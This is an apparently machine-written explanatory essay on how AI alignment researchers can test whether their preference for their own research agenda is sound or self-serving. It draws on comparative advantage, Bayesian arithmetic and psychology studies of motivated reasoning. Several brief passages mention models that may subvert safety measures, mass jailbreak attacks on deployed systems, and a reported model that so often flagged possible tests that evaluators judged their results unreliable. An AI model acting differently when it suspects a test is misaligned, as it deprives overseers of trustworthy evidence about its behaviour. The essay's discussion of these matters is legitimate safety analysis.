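# How AI alignment researchers can check whether their case for their own agenda is sound or self-serving

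## Importance, fit and comparative advantage in choosing an alignment agenda

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their makers and users intend. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also include intended goals and values in their definition of alignment. They add that in practice most researchers work only on behaviour, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. The field is divided into research agendas, each with its own methods and its own account of how it would help make AI safe. The following definitions of four agendas come from two surveys, Arb Research's third annual review of the field and *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025). Interpretability researchers work out what a trained model's internal parts compute,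 hoping to predict how it will act in untested situations. Evaluations researchers build tests for whether a model has a given capability or tendency. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI when people cannot practically judge its output themselves. AI control researchers assume that the model may be trying to subvert safety measures, and design protocols for getting useful work out of it anyway.

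Researchers often believe that the alignment agenda they work on is also the one that most needs work. They may be right, or they may be rationalizing, which means building a plausible case for a conclusion they wanted on other grounds, usually without noticing. Researchers have proposed several ways to check which it is, and most of the evidence on those checks comes from psychology and the study of science. But "I should work on this" combines several claims, and a check that helps test one can be useless for another.

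### Three claims

The importance claim is that an agenda matters more than others, whoever works on it. The fit claim is that a particular person would do unusually well on it. The comparative advantage claim is that this person would give up less other useful work by taking up the agenda than someone else would.

Suppose that person i working on agenda j produces value

w_j × p_ij

where w_j is the importance of the agenda and p_ij is how productive the person is on it. The importance claim is about w_j. The fit claim compares p_ij with other people's productivity on the same agenda. For comparative advantage, take two researchers, A and B, and two agendas, 1 and 2. A has the comparative advantage in agenda 1 if p_A1/p_A2 is larger than p_B1/p_B2. If it is smaller, B has it.

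An agenda's importance doesn't affect which researcher has a comparative advantage in it, because importance multiplies each researcher's output on that agenda by the same factor, which cancels when their outputs are compared. A researcher can therefore have a comparative advantage in an agenda that hardly matters, or be right that an agenda matters most and still be the wrong person to work on it.

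Here is a case with numbers, in units of value that already include importance:

| Researcher | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 1 |

Suppose researcher A would produce 6 units on interpretability or 4 on evaluations, and researcher B would produce 5 or 1. If each agenda needs exactly one person, A should do evaluations, even though A is better than B at both and would probably describe interpretability as the obvious choice. With A on evaluations and B on interpretability, the pair produces 4 + 5 = 9 units, compared with 6 + 1 = 7 the other way round. A is 1.5 times as productive on interpretability as on evaluations (6/4), while B is 5 times as productive (5/1). Moving A off interpretability loses 2 units, while moving B off it loses 4.

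Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, gives a more everyday example. LeBron James may well be able to mow his lawn faster than anyone else, but in the two hours it takes him he could earn $30,000 by filming a commercial. Comparative advantage can also mean that people should do work they are bad at. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a character called Dave who should take a research job even though he is worse at research than at outreach, and worse at research than the only other candidate, because she would lose more by taking it.

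All of this assumes that each agenda has room for only one person. If A and B can both work on interpretability without getting in each other's way, they should, because their total is then 6 + 5 = 11, compared with 9 if A works on evaluations. If overlap between them wastes more than 2 of those 11 units, A should move to evaluations. A's skill at interpretability isn't enough to decide the question in either case, because the answer also depends on how good B is when there is one place per agenda, and on how much the agenda matters when there is unlimited room.

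The ratios also show how far each researcher can underestimate the importance of evaluations and still be working on the right agenda. Suppose evaluations matter m times as much as the table assumes. Ignoring crowding, A should switch once m exceeds 1.5, because 4m is then more than 6, but B should switch only once m exceeds 5. The right choice for a versatile researcher like A is much more sensitive to the importance claim than it is for a specialist like B, so A has more to gain from checking that claim.

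### How crowded is an agenda?

According to 80,000 Hours, comparative advantage should change a person's decision only if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each extra worker adds less than the one before, or if the roles depend on each other, as events depend on marketing. People must also respond to one another's choices. If A insists on interpretability and there is only one place, B has to do evaluations and contributes 1, so the pair produces 2 units less than it could have. If B instead insists on evaluations, A should do interpretability.

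Headcounts give a rough idea of how close alignment is to the one-place case. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical side of the field has roughly 600 full-time equivalents. Adding up its list by category gives about 122 on interpretability, 100 on evaluations and 8 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. These numbers are imprecise and more than a year old. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. Each organisation is assigned a single category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep being revised upward, and inferred that the current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

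Arb Research counts differently, and puts more than 500 full-time equivalents, "in some sense", on iterative alignment alone, which means nudging models into shape by training on their outputs. This work mostly happens in AI companies, so the other count can't include all of these people, because its total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta is only 90. Researchers who want to believe their own agenda is neglected can therefore choose the count that supports that belief.

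Headcount is only a proxy for whether an agenda needs more people, since one with 120 may have room for a thousand and one with 8 may have enough. 80,000 Hours suspects, without being sure, that one more person changes the returns very little in a large population, which would make comparative advantage matter most in small groups and teams. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that two people rarely choose between the same two single-vacancy jobs, and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps because they look only at what they can supply and forget demand. That seems about right for someone choosing between large agendas at large organisations, for whom the best choice is the agenda with the highest w_j × p_ij at the present margin. But the table above is fairly realistic for a five-person group deciding who builds the test suite.

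Researchers can also misjudge their comparative advantage by comparing themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes people who conclude that starting projects is not their strength because their friends are better at it, although hardly anyone in the wider community can do it. An interpretability researcher surrounded by excellent interpretability researchers could similarly underestimate their advantage in that field, while the only person in the same office who knows some statistics could overestimate how well suited they are to evaluations.

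### How a wanted conclusion finds its reasons

Researchers have to estimate every quantity in the formula because none can be measured directly. Their years of training, their reputations, their jobs and their fondness for their colleagues give them a stake in the answer.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that a stake like that biases how people search for reasons. People can't believe whatever they please, because they try to be rational and to find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But someone who wants a conclusion searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it further. They accept the conclusion if they can build a reasonable case for it, and otherwise give it up, often reluctantly. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to expect academic success recalls more past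 successes than failures, and builds a theory of why people with a personality like theirs tend to do well.

The reasoner doesn't notice that their goal steered the search, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier psychologists, calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". An interpretability researcher in this position would accurately remember the times when looking inside a model revealed something that behavioural tests had missed, but would less often recall the projects that went nowhere.

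On this account, people can deceive themselves only as far as they can find respectable arguments, and alignment researchers can find plenty. Every agenda comes with a theory of change, which explains how the work leads to safer AI and rests on assumptions that nobody can yet confirm or refute. Arb Research lists several assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, that a model would find it hard to deceive without practice, and that training for what people want will also remove what they do not want. A researcher with a stake in iterative alignment can accept all of these without embarrassment, and one with a stake in a rival agenda can reject them just as comfortably. Having a good argument for one's own agenda is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, since a researcher who is rationalizing will have one too.

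Kunda opens with an objection that critics raised in the 1970s, that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning had an innocent explanation. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who moved from studying the brain basis of cognitive bias to alignment in 2022, reports a formal proof of a similar point by Little (2025). If an observer has only a proxy for people's motives and does not know their earlier beliefs, there is always a hypothetical reasoner with no motive but different starting beliefs who would reach the same opinions. So nobody can tell from a colleague's opinions alone whether the colleague is rationalizing. This matters less to a researcher choosing an agenda than to psychologists, because a lopsided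 sample of evidence is misleading whether or not a wish lies behind it.

The mechanism probably operates in alignment researchers too, but nobody has measured how strongly. The essay describes the typical experiment as a simple lab task in which students or paid online participants give ratings on a scale. Choosing what to work on for five years involves far more deliberation, and colleagues who argue back, but also far more steps at which a preference can enter.

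### Why specialty and belief go together

Suppose a survey found that interpretability researchers rate interpretability highest and evaluations researchers rate evaluations highest. Three quite different histories would produce that result.

A researcher's specialty can shape their belief about what matters, even without vanity. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* compares alignment researchers to the blind men and the elephant, because each knows part of the problem and over-applies that part to the whole. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* warns that the detail it gives a topic mostly reflects familiarity, not importance. Most maps of the field carry no such warning. The essay on bias is a candid example of the same tendency. While researching it, its author came to give more weight to other causes of confirmation bias, but kept the focus on motivated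 reasoning because it was the topic they knew best.

The belief can also come first. Suppose someone compared the options, decided that evaluations mattered most, and then spent three years getting good at them. Their opinion now matches their skills, but the match is no reason for suspicion. People do sometimes move away from their training because they judge other work more important. 80,000 Hours describes how Greg Lewis, a qualified doctor, researched the direct impact of clinical medicine and decided that he could do more good elsewhere. He considered his training again only after that, as a reason to think he had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks, where few of the other researchers were doctors.

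Or a researcher's expertise may have revealed value in an agenda that outsiders cannot see. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers who interviewed them about specific cases found that they were using cues not yet in the nursing or medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An outsider who dismissed the nurses as biased towards their own ward would have been wrong. Interpretability researchers may likewise know things about the promise of interpretability that nobody else is in a position to know.

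One career can combine these histories. A researcher might pick an agenda for good reasons in 2022, get better at it, learn real things about its value, and by 2026 be unable to take a case against it seriously. Trying to remember which came first is of limited help, since on Kunda's account the wish distorts memory. The nurses' case suggests it is more reliable to examine how the researcher became confident, because the nurses' confidence deserved trust due to the conditions under which they had acquired it.

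### What slow feedback does

In 2009, Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein, who had spent much of his studying experts with superb intuitions, published what they could agree on. Intuition becomes reliable when the environment contains stable relationships between cues and outcomes, and when people get enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them. Firefighting and much of medicine meet these conditions, but stock picking and long-term political forecasting do not. People can't tell from their own confidence which kind of environment they are in, because confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and thin, repetitive evidence can be very consistent.

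*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* applies these conditions to alignment and concludes that broad questions about alignment and the future of AI offer "little to none" of the feedback required. That is fair, but alignment researchers get plenty of quick feedback on narrower questions. An attack on a model's safeguards either works or fails, and Casper and Mindermann mention one competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 deployed systems. An interpretability researcher who predicts that changing one component will change a model's answer can find out the same afternoon whether the prediction was right.

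Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, in which professionals have real skill at some tasks in their field and none at others, and neither they nor onlookers can easily tell which are which. Their example is the financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will do well but not whether its stock is underpriced. Similarly, an alignment researcher may be good at predicting whether an experiment will work but not at judging whether their agenda deserves more people than it has, and daily success at predicting experiments can easily make them feel competent to judge the agenda.

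A claim about an agenda's importance can be settled only by how advanced AI turns out, and by then it will be too late for the claim to guide research. The evidence available sooner is weak. Casper and Mindermann say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that assessing loss-of-control risk is much more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science. Some of the feedback may also mislead. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model's output referred to the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. A researcher whose training method earns good scores on such a test may have made a safer model, or one that is better at recognising tests. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for settings that teach the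 wrong lesson. In the classic case, an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands and was spreading the disease.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitions, so their conclusions may apply less directly to claims about importance, which researchers usually defend with explicit arguments that other people can inspect line by line. Inspection catches bad inferences, but it is much less useful for checking the inputs, such as how likely a model is to deceive its overseers, or how much a partial understanding of its internals would help. Somebody still made those judgments in one step, and no feedback has ever corrected them. Agendas about systems that do not exist yet also leave more room for bias, because the researchers may never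 find out that they are wrong, whereas those who work on failures in deployed systems find out fairly soon.

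## What makes a check informative

No outcome will arrive in time to settle whether an agenda is important, so researchers who suspect they are rationalizing have to examine their own reasoning instead. The obvious checks are too easy to pass. For instance, writing down three good arguments for the agenda is very weak evidence that the case for it is sound, because people who are fooling themselves can nearly always do it too.

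A check is informative only if a rationalizing researcher would fail it often, and more often than a sound reasoner would. If only one in five researchers passes a check, whether or not they are rationalizing, the check is hard, but passing it is no evidence of sound reasoning.

### The arithmetic of passing and failing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

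odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the claim is sound divided by the probability that it is a rationalization. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is sound divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is a rationalization.

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that their case is sound rather than rationalized. If 90 per cent of sound cases and 70 per cent of rationalized ones pass a check, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and passing raises the researcher's confidence from 50 per cent to 56 per cent. If 70 per cent of sound cases and 20 per cent of rationalized ones pass, the ratio is 3.5 and confidence rises to 78 per cent. Passing the second check is much stronger evidence, even though that check wrongly fails three times as many sound cases.

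| Check | Sound cases that pass | Rationalized cases that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Demanding | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

Failing the easy check is slightly stronger evidence against a case than failing the demanding one, because so few sound cases fail it. But it happens less often. If the case is as likely to be sound as not, a researcher would fail the easy check 20 per cent of the time and the demanding one 55 per cent. An easy check can therefore be worth ten minutes, as long as the researcher takes very little comfort from passing.

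How confident someone should be after a check also depends on how confident they were before it. If they think there is only a 20 per cent chance that their reasoning is sound, passing the demanding check raises that to 47 per cent, so their reasoning is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

These pass rates are invented. Nobody has measured them for alignment researchers, and doing so would be difficult because the experimenter would need an independent way to tell who was rationalizing. In practice, researchers have to guess how they would have done on the check if they were fooling themselves. That guess can also be biased, but it at least makes them consider the rationalizers' pass rate, which is the right number to focus on.

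### Why two passes are worth less than they look

Passing one demanding check raises confidence to 78 per cent. Passing a second raises it to 92 per cent if the ratios can be multiplied (3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25). Multiplying them is valid only if, both among people who are rationalizing and among people who aren't, those who pass the first check are no more or less likely than the rest to pass the second.

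Suppose the rationalizers who passed the first check did so because they are good at arguing with themselves, and 80 per cent of them also pass the second, compared with 90 per cent of the sound reasoners who passed the first. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, so passing the second check raises confidence only from 78 per cent to 80. Among people who had never taken the first check, the second could still have pass rates of 70 per cent for sound reasoners and 20 per cent for rationalizers. It adds little here because it mostly catches people the first check has already caught.

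A second check is likely to add little if the same person runs it in the same mood. A researcher who has just had a paper accepted will remember the agenda's successes during both checks, so repeating the check that afternoon is worth almost nothing. A second check adds more when something about it is different, such as the scorer, the evidence, or the week. Having a colleague from the same team score it helps only partly, because they have much the same stake in the answer.

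### How strong is the bias?

How often rationalizers pass a check depends on how much a preference can distort the way someone handles evidence while they are trying to be fair. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested this on one group of 126 politics students and then another of 136, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

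In one of Taber and Lodge's tasks, each student could open 8 of 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by the group that had made them. The third of students who knew most about politics chose like-minded groups 70 to 75 per cent of the time. On average, a well-informed opponent of gun control opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. In another task, students rated four arguments for a policy and four against, which people in earlier samples had rated equally strong on average. The students rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. The most knowledgeable students and those with the strongest views spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on opposing arguments than on friendly ones. Almost all the thoughts students listed about opposing arguments were attacks. After reading the balanced set, the best-informed third of those rating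 affirmative action arguments held views about 27 per cent more extreme than when they began.

All of the students received instructions to be objective, so the experiments can't show whether the instructions helped a little. But they do show that a lot of bias can remain despite such instructions. Sincerely resolving to be fair before comparing agendas probably does little to protect an alignment researcher from bias.

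In Taber and Lodge's study, the least knowledgeable students showed little or no bias in their ratings, which is an uncomfortable result for experts. Later work is more reassuring about careful thinkers. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased benchmark and found that more analytic people came closer to it. *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning*, a preregistered study of 504 people in the UK, found motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics. For political topics, the study found it 20 times more likely that reflective people show less motivated reasoning than that they show more. These two studies measured thinking style, while Taber and Lodge measured knowledge. Alignment researchers tend to be both knowledgeable and reflective, and nobody has tested which trait has the stronger effect on bias. Seth Herd's essay *Motivated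 reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* concludes from the wider literature that expertise usually neither increases nor reduces bias.

Taber and Lodge's students chose among highly partisan sources, but people also favour evidence that supports their views in other settings. Herd reports that *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues (2009), found a mean odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of information that agreed with people's existing views, or roughly two articles that agreed for each one that disagreed. Researchers who know their field usually already know the main arguments on every side, so their bias may lie more in which arguments they stop to think about.

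People can also fail to look for contrary evidence even when they are able to. In the Wason selection task, psychologists give people a rule such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back" and ask which of four cards they would turn over to test it. Only about a quarter of people choose the card showing an even number, which they need to check because a vowel on its other side would break the rule. Dawson and colleagues (2002) made the rule personal by falsely telling some participants that it implied they might die early, or by giving them a rule that expressed an unflattering stereotype about them. According to Herd, about 50 per cent of people who wanted the rule to be false tested it properly, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might quickly see which experiment would expose a weakness in a rival agenda,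 but never think of the equivalent experiment for their own.

### Do small biases add up?

Each of these experiments isolates one step of reasoning. Herd argues that choosing an agenda takes many steps, and that modest biases at each one add up to a large bias because each step feeds the next. A researcher frames the question, selects evidence, evaluates it and later remembers it. They also rely on colleagues who have gone through the same four steps with their own biases, so bias can enter in eight places.

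Herd gives each bias a multiplier on the odds, in the same units as a likelihood ratio. For someone who takes care to read all sides but is attached to their own framing, the multipliers are 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for selecting evidence, 1.12 for evaluating it and 1.1 for remembering it. The same four apply again for social influence. The product of all eight is 2.86, which Herd reduces to 2.30 because the biases don't always push in the same direction. This person would then feel 69 per cent confident in a claim that deserves 50 per cent.

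| Herd's type of thinker | Combined multiplier | What a fair 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about selecting evidence | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated and in an echo chamber | 44.70 | 97% |

Herd stresses that these estimates are very rough. No study has measured the combined effect, the framing figures are what Herd calls a "pure wild guess", and the social figures mostly copy the individual ones. If we keep only selection, evaluation and memory for the thinker in the second row, the product is about 1.36 before any reduction, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 58. So more than half of that thinker's bias comes from the guesses. There is also no strong reason why rating congenial evidence 12 per cent higher should multiply the odds by exactly 1.12.

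The argument that biases compound is still plausible, and a check on one step, such as making sure to read critics of the agenda, leaves the others unchecked. A researcher can read a balanced set of papers and still rate the arguments they agree with as stronger, as Taber and Lodge's students did.

### When bias and honest disagreement look the same

The equivalence result in Little (2025) shows why it is hard to catch a rationalizer from outside. One interpretability researcher might have good evidence from past work and honestly start at odds of 3 to 1 that interpretability matters most. Another might have no such evidence and ought to start at 1 to 1, but wants interpretability to matter, and that wish triples the odds to 3 to 1. If both then read a new result with a likelihood ratio of 2, both end at 6 to 1. They will keep agreeing however many results they both read, although only the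 first is reasoning well.

Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that to detect motivated reasoning, an observer has to know how much the evidence should have changed people's beliefs, as well as what they believed before and after seeing it. When people argue about a new interpretability result, they are usually arguing about how much it should change their beliefs.

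Even looking for flaws in unwelcome papers can be reasonable. *Reasoning about climate change* notes that when evidence conflicts with much of what someone knows and its source may be unreliable, doubting the source can be rational. An interpretability researcher would be hard on a paper claiming that interpretability is useless whether they were reasoning soundly or rationalizing, so their harshness has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1.

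Some experiments avoid this problem. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) asked people for their median estimate of a politically charged quantity, the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be honest then told them that the truth was above or below their estimate. Because they considered both equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust the source. They still put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on seven topics including crime and climate change. Motivated reasoning is therefore real, even if many older demonstrations of it are ambiguous.

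The order in which a rational person learns things shouldn't affect what they conclude. Little and Nunnari tested whether it affects people's views on ballot measures. In their first study, people learned which party supported a measure either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference to their judgments. In Little and Nunnari's second study, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the measure were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 per cent.

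Having to argue for something may bias people more than belonging to a side does. The evidence comes from an experiment on ballot measures, in which people had held their positions for a few minutes, but alignment researchers are in a similar situation whenever they write a grant proposal or defend their agenda at a workshop. It seems sensible to run a check before starting the proposal, when they don't yet have a case to defend.

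### Can people see their own bias?

People are bad at detecting their own biases by introspection, psychologists have found, even though they know things about their own motives that an observer doesn't. Psychologists call the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself the bias blind spot. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reviews studies in which people denied being influenced by common biases such as wishful thinking. Even people who admitted to past biases denied that their current beliefs were biased. A researcher who says "I have thought about it and I don't believe I'm rationalizing" therefore gives little information about whether their case is sound, because a researcher with a self-serving case would say the same.

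Cusimano and Lombrozo then found an exception. In two surveys, of 122 and 225 adults, people felt justified in holding some beliefs they considered morally good, even when they thought they lacked evidence for them. In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo induced people to reason in a morally biased way. The participants recognised and approved of the influence of moral considerations on their reasoning, and no longer attributed more of this bias to others than to themselves.

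This may matter more in alignment than in most sciences, because many alignment researchers think that lives depend on their work. A researcher could believe that they ought to have faith in their agenda because doubt would demoralise the team or slow down urgent work. They might readily admit to being biased and carry on, so it is better to ask them whether the evidence alone would persuade them. People may be less frank about self-interest, though. Cusimano and Lombrozo expected their participants to reject mere usefulness as a reason for belief, and a researcher's moral reasons for favouring an agenda are usually mixed with an interest in salary and reputation.

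### What reduces bias

Because good intentions and introspection do so little, a check has to change what the researcher does. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling participants to be fair made little difference, but having them ask this question largely removed the usual bias towards the study that supported their existing view.

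An alignment researcher can ask the same question. Suppose an interpretability tool fails to find a flaw that the experimenters planted in a model, and an interpretability researcher dismisses the experiment because the model was too small. The researcher can ask whether they would have accepted a success on a model of that size. The question works less well for claims about importance, because they seldom rest on a single study whose result the researcher can imagine reversed.

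A related method is to ask for the judgment before revealing the fact. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told one group a fact that bore on a political belief and asked another group what they would believe if it were true. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people who were told the fact changed their beliefs less than those who considered it hypothetically, particularly when the fact was unwelcome.

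Training can also help. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people spend a single session either playing a computer game that gave them feedback on their own biases or watching an instructional video. The biases included confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. The game reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months or more later, while the video reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times. These results came from questionnaires about the biases people had been taught to avoid, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) ran a field test on 290 graduate students. The students solved an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, some before the training and some after it. Those already trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

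That is unusually good evidence for a debiasing method, because nothing in the case reminded the students of the training. But the students had no personal stake in the answer. The training may make an alignment researcher better at testing hypotheses in general and still help little when the hypothesis is that their own work over the last four years was worthwhile.

Making people explain themselves to someone else is the other common remedy, and it can easily backfire. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They found that people think more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and more about how they reached the judgment than what it was. When people know what the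 audience thinks, they tend to drift towards its view, and when they have already committed themselves, they tend to put their effort into defending what they did. A researcher who presents an established agenda to a funder known to like it is already committed and knows the audience's view. They would do better to explain their reasoning while they are still choosing an agenda, to someone whose preferences they can't guess, although such a person may be hard to find in a field this small.

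## Would you recommend the agenda to someone with different skills?

A researcher who says "interpretability is the most important work in alignment, and it's also what I'm best at" may be right on both counts, but the two claims are hard to examine together. To separate them, the researcher can use the skill-swap test, which means asking whether they would recommend their agenda to someone equally capable with different skills. The recommendation should usually hold if their case rests on the agenda's importance, but not if it rests on their own fit for the work.

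### Running the test

The researcher begins by writing a description of the other person, preferably a real colleague, because a researcher who invents someone tends to give them whatever skills lead to the desired answer. The colleague should be about as experienced as the researcher, as free to switch agendas, and able to do competent work on the agenda after some months of study. Advising a lawyer who has never programmed to avoid interpretability wouldn't help the researcher check for bias, since almost anyone would give the same advice.

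Next, the researcher writes down what they would advise this colleague to work on for the next few years, and why. After that, they list the reasons for their own choice and label each as a claim about importance or about fit. For example, "Models may behave well only when they notice a test" is about importance, while "I can find my way around a new model faster than anyone in my office" is about fit. Reasons about fit can differ between the two lists, but a reason about importance applies to the colleague just as much. If the researcher gives such a reason for their own choice but ignores it when advising the colleague, it probably had little influence on that choice.

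Suppose Nadia has spent four years on interpretability and is twice as productive at it as she would be on evaluations. Her colleague Tom, a statistician, would be twice as productive on evaluations as on interpretability.

Nadia might answer yes, Tom should retrain, because a model that recognises tests can pass any evaluation and only its internals would reveal this. That argument doesn't depend on Nadia's own skills, so she has to defend it as a claim about importance, including by showing that a partial understanding of the internals would catch such a model. Ignoring crowding, Tom should do interpretability only if a unit of work on it is worth more than two units on evaluations. Nadia may have been saying for years that interpretability matters more without noticing that she needed it to matter twice as much. And if she would send Tom into a field that already has over a hundred people,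 she should be able to say how many more she would send before giving the next statistician different advice.

Or she might say no, Tom should build evaluations, because he is good at measurement and would be slow at interpretability. Her reason for choosing interpretability is then that she is fast at it. With these productivities, she is right to stay as long as interpretability is worth at least half as much as evaluations per unit of work, and right about Tom as long as it is worth no more than twice as much. Both choices could therefore be correct even if evaluations are the more important agenda. Unless Nadia has a separate argument about importance, she should stop telling funders that the field needs interpretability most. She should also check whether she really is twice as good at interpretability as she is at evaluations.

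She can learn more by imagining Tom with different skills. If she would still recommend interpretability to him when he was four times as productive on evaluations as on interpretability, she must think interpretability is more than four times as important. That claim is easier to dispute than "interpretability matters most".

### Switching between the two claims

It is a warning sign if a researcher switches between saying that their agenda matters most and saying that it suits their skills, depending on which claim is being challenged. Suppose a critic tells Nadia that interpretability has produced few methods that developers rely on, and she replies that it is what she is good at. The next week a friend points out that she would be good at evaluations too, and she replies that interpretability matters most. Each reply might be reasonable in a different conversation, but neither answers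 the objection.

A researcher can reasonably rely on both claims at once, but then a good objection to either should weaken the overall case. If Nadia accepts that interpretability is only half as important as she thought, her case for working on it should become half as strong, however good she is at it. She can check whether her confidence ever falls after such objections, which is much easier if she has written down beforehand which claim her case depends on most.

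Personal fit is a convenient argument to fall back on when a researcher's other reasons for an agenda are challenged. A commenter on *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a general form of motivated reasoning. People find a variable in the argument that is imprecise, or about which they can claim unique knowledge, and adjust it until they get the conclusion they want. The commenter's example is "what I am good at personally and how good at it I am". If Nadia defends her agenda by citing her talent for it, most of her colleagues will be too polite to disagree, even if they would dispute her theory of deceptive models.

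### Does liking the work count as fit?

The post is about newcomers to effective altruism who wanted to keep working on climate change or gender equality. Because they had studied the subject and felt motivated, they concluded that their personal fit was excellent and that this work must be the most valuable thing they could do. The post argues that many of them overestimated their fit, underestimated how much careers differ in impact, or were committed to one cause while believing they were committed to doing the most good. It recommends finding high-impact options first, then considering fit.

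Several commenters disagreed. One argued that motivation and existing roots in a field are a big part of fit. Someone who moves from climate change to AI safety out of duty, without excitement, will have to compete with people who already have the expertise and find it easier to work hard. Another pointed out that learning a new field takes time away from useful work in the old one. A commenter from 80,000 Hours granted that being drawn to a problem raises someone's fit for working on it, but thought it "way too quick" to conclude that their fit must be higher there than elsewhere. Another commenter agreed with the post but rarely saw people give the same advice to alignment researchers who do interpretability because they already liked it.

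The commenters are right to count motivation, but it counts as part of productivity, so its effect is limited. If enthusiasm makes Nadia 50 per cent more productive, it can make up for interpretability being somewhat less important than evaluations, but not for its being half as important. She can estimate how much her choice depends on enthusiasm by imagining a colleague with her skills who finds both agendas equally interesting. If she would recommend evaluations to that colleague, she is staying in interpretability because she enjoys it. That may be a good enough reason, particularly if she has tried evaluations and was miserable. If she has never tried it, she is only guessing how enthusiastic she would be.

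80,000 Hours judges a person's fit for a job by comparing them with the other people likely to take it. By that standard, "I'm pretty analytical, so I should do research" is a bad argument in a community full of analytical people. "I'm good at linear algebra, so I should do interpretability" has the same flaw.

So a researcher who answers no to the skill-swap test needs information about other people, and 80,000 Hours suggests getting it from whoever is hiring. It recommends asking how much the researcher would contribute, how much the next-best candidate would, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. To put a number on their contribution, the researcher can ask how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of their work. A manager at an interpretability group can reasonably judge whether Nadia is better than the other applicants, but has much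 the same stake as she does in whether interpretability matters.

Comparative advantage is easier to judge when two people can compare themselves directly. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better manager and Matt could earn relatively more, so Todd became chief executive, even though he might have done more good by earning had he been choosing alone. Most researchers can't make this comparison because they don't know who else is choosing. 80,000 Hours therefore advises starting with the option that would be best for someone choosing alone, and adjusting for comparative advantage only as far as the evidence allows.

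### Why either answer can come from someone who is fooling themselves

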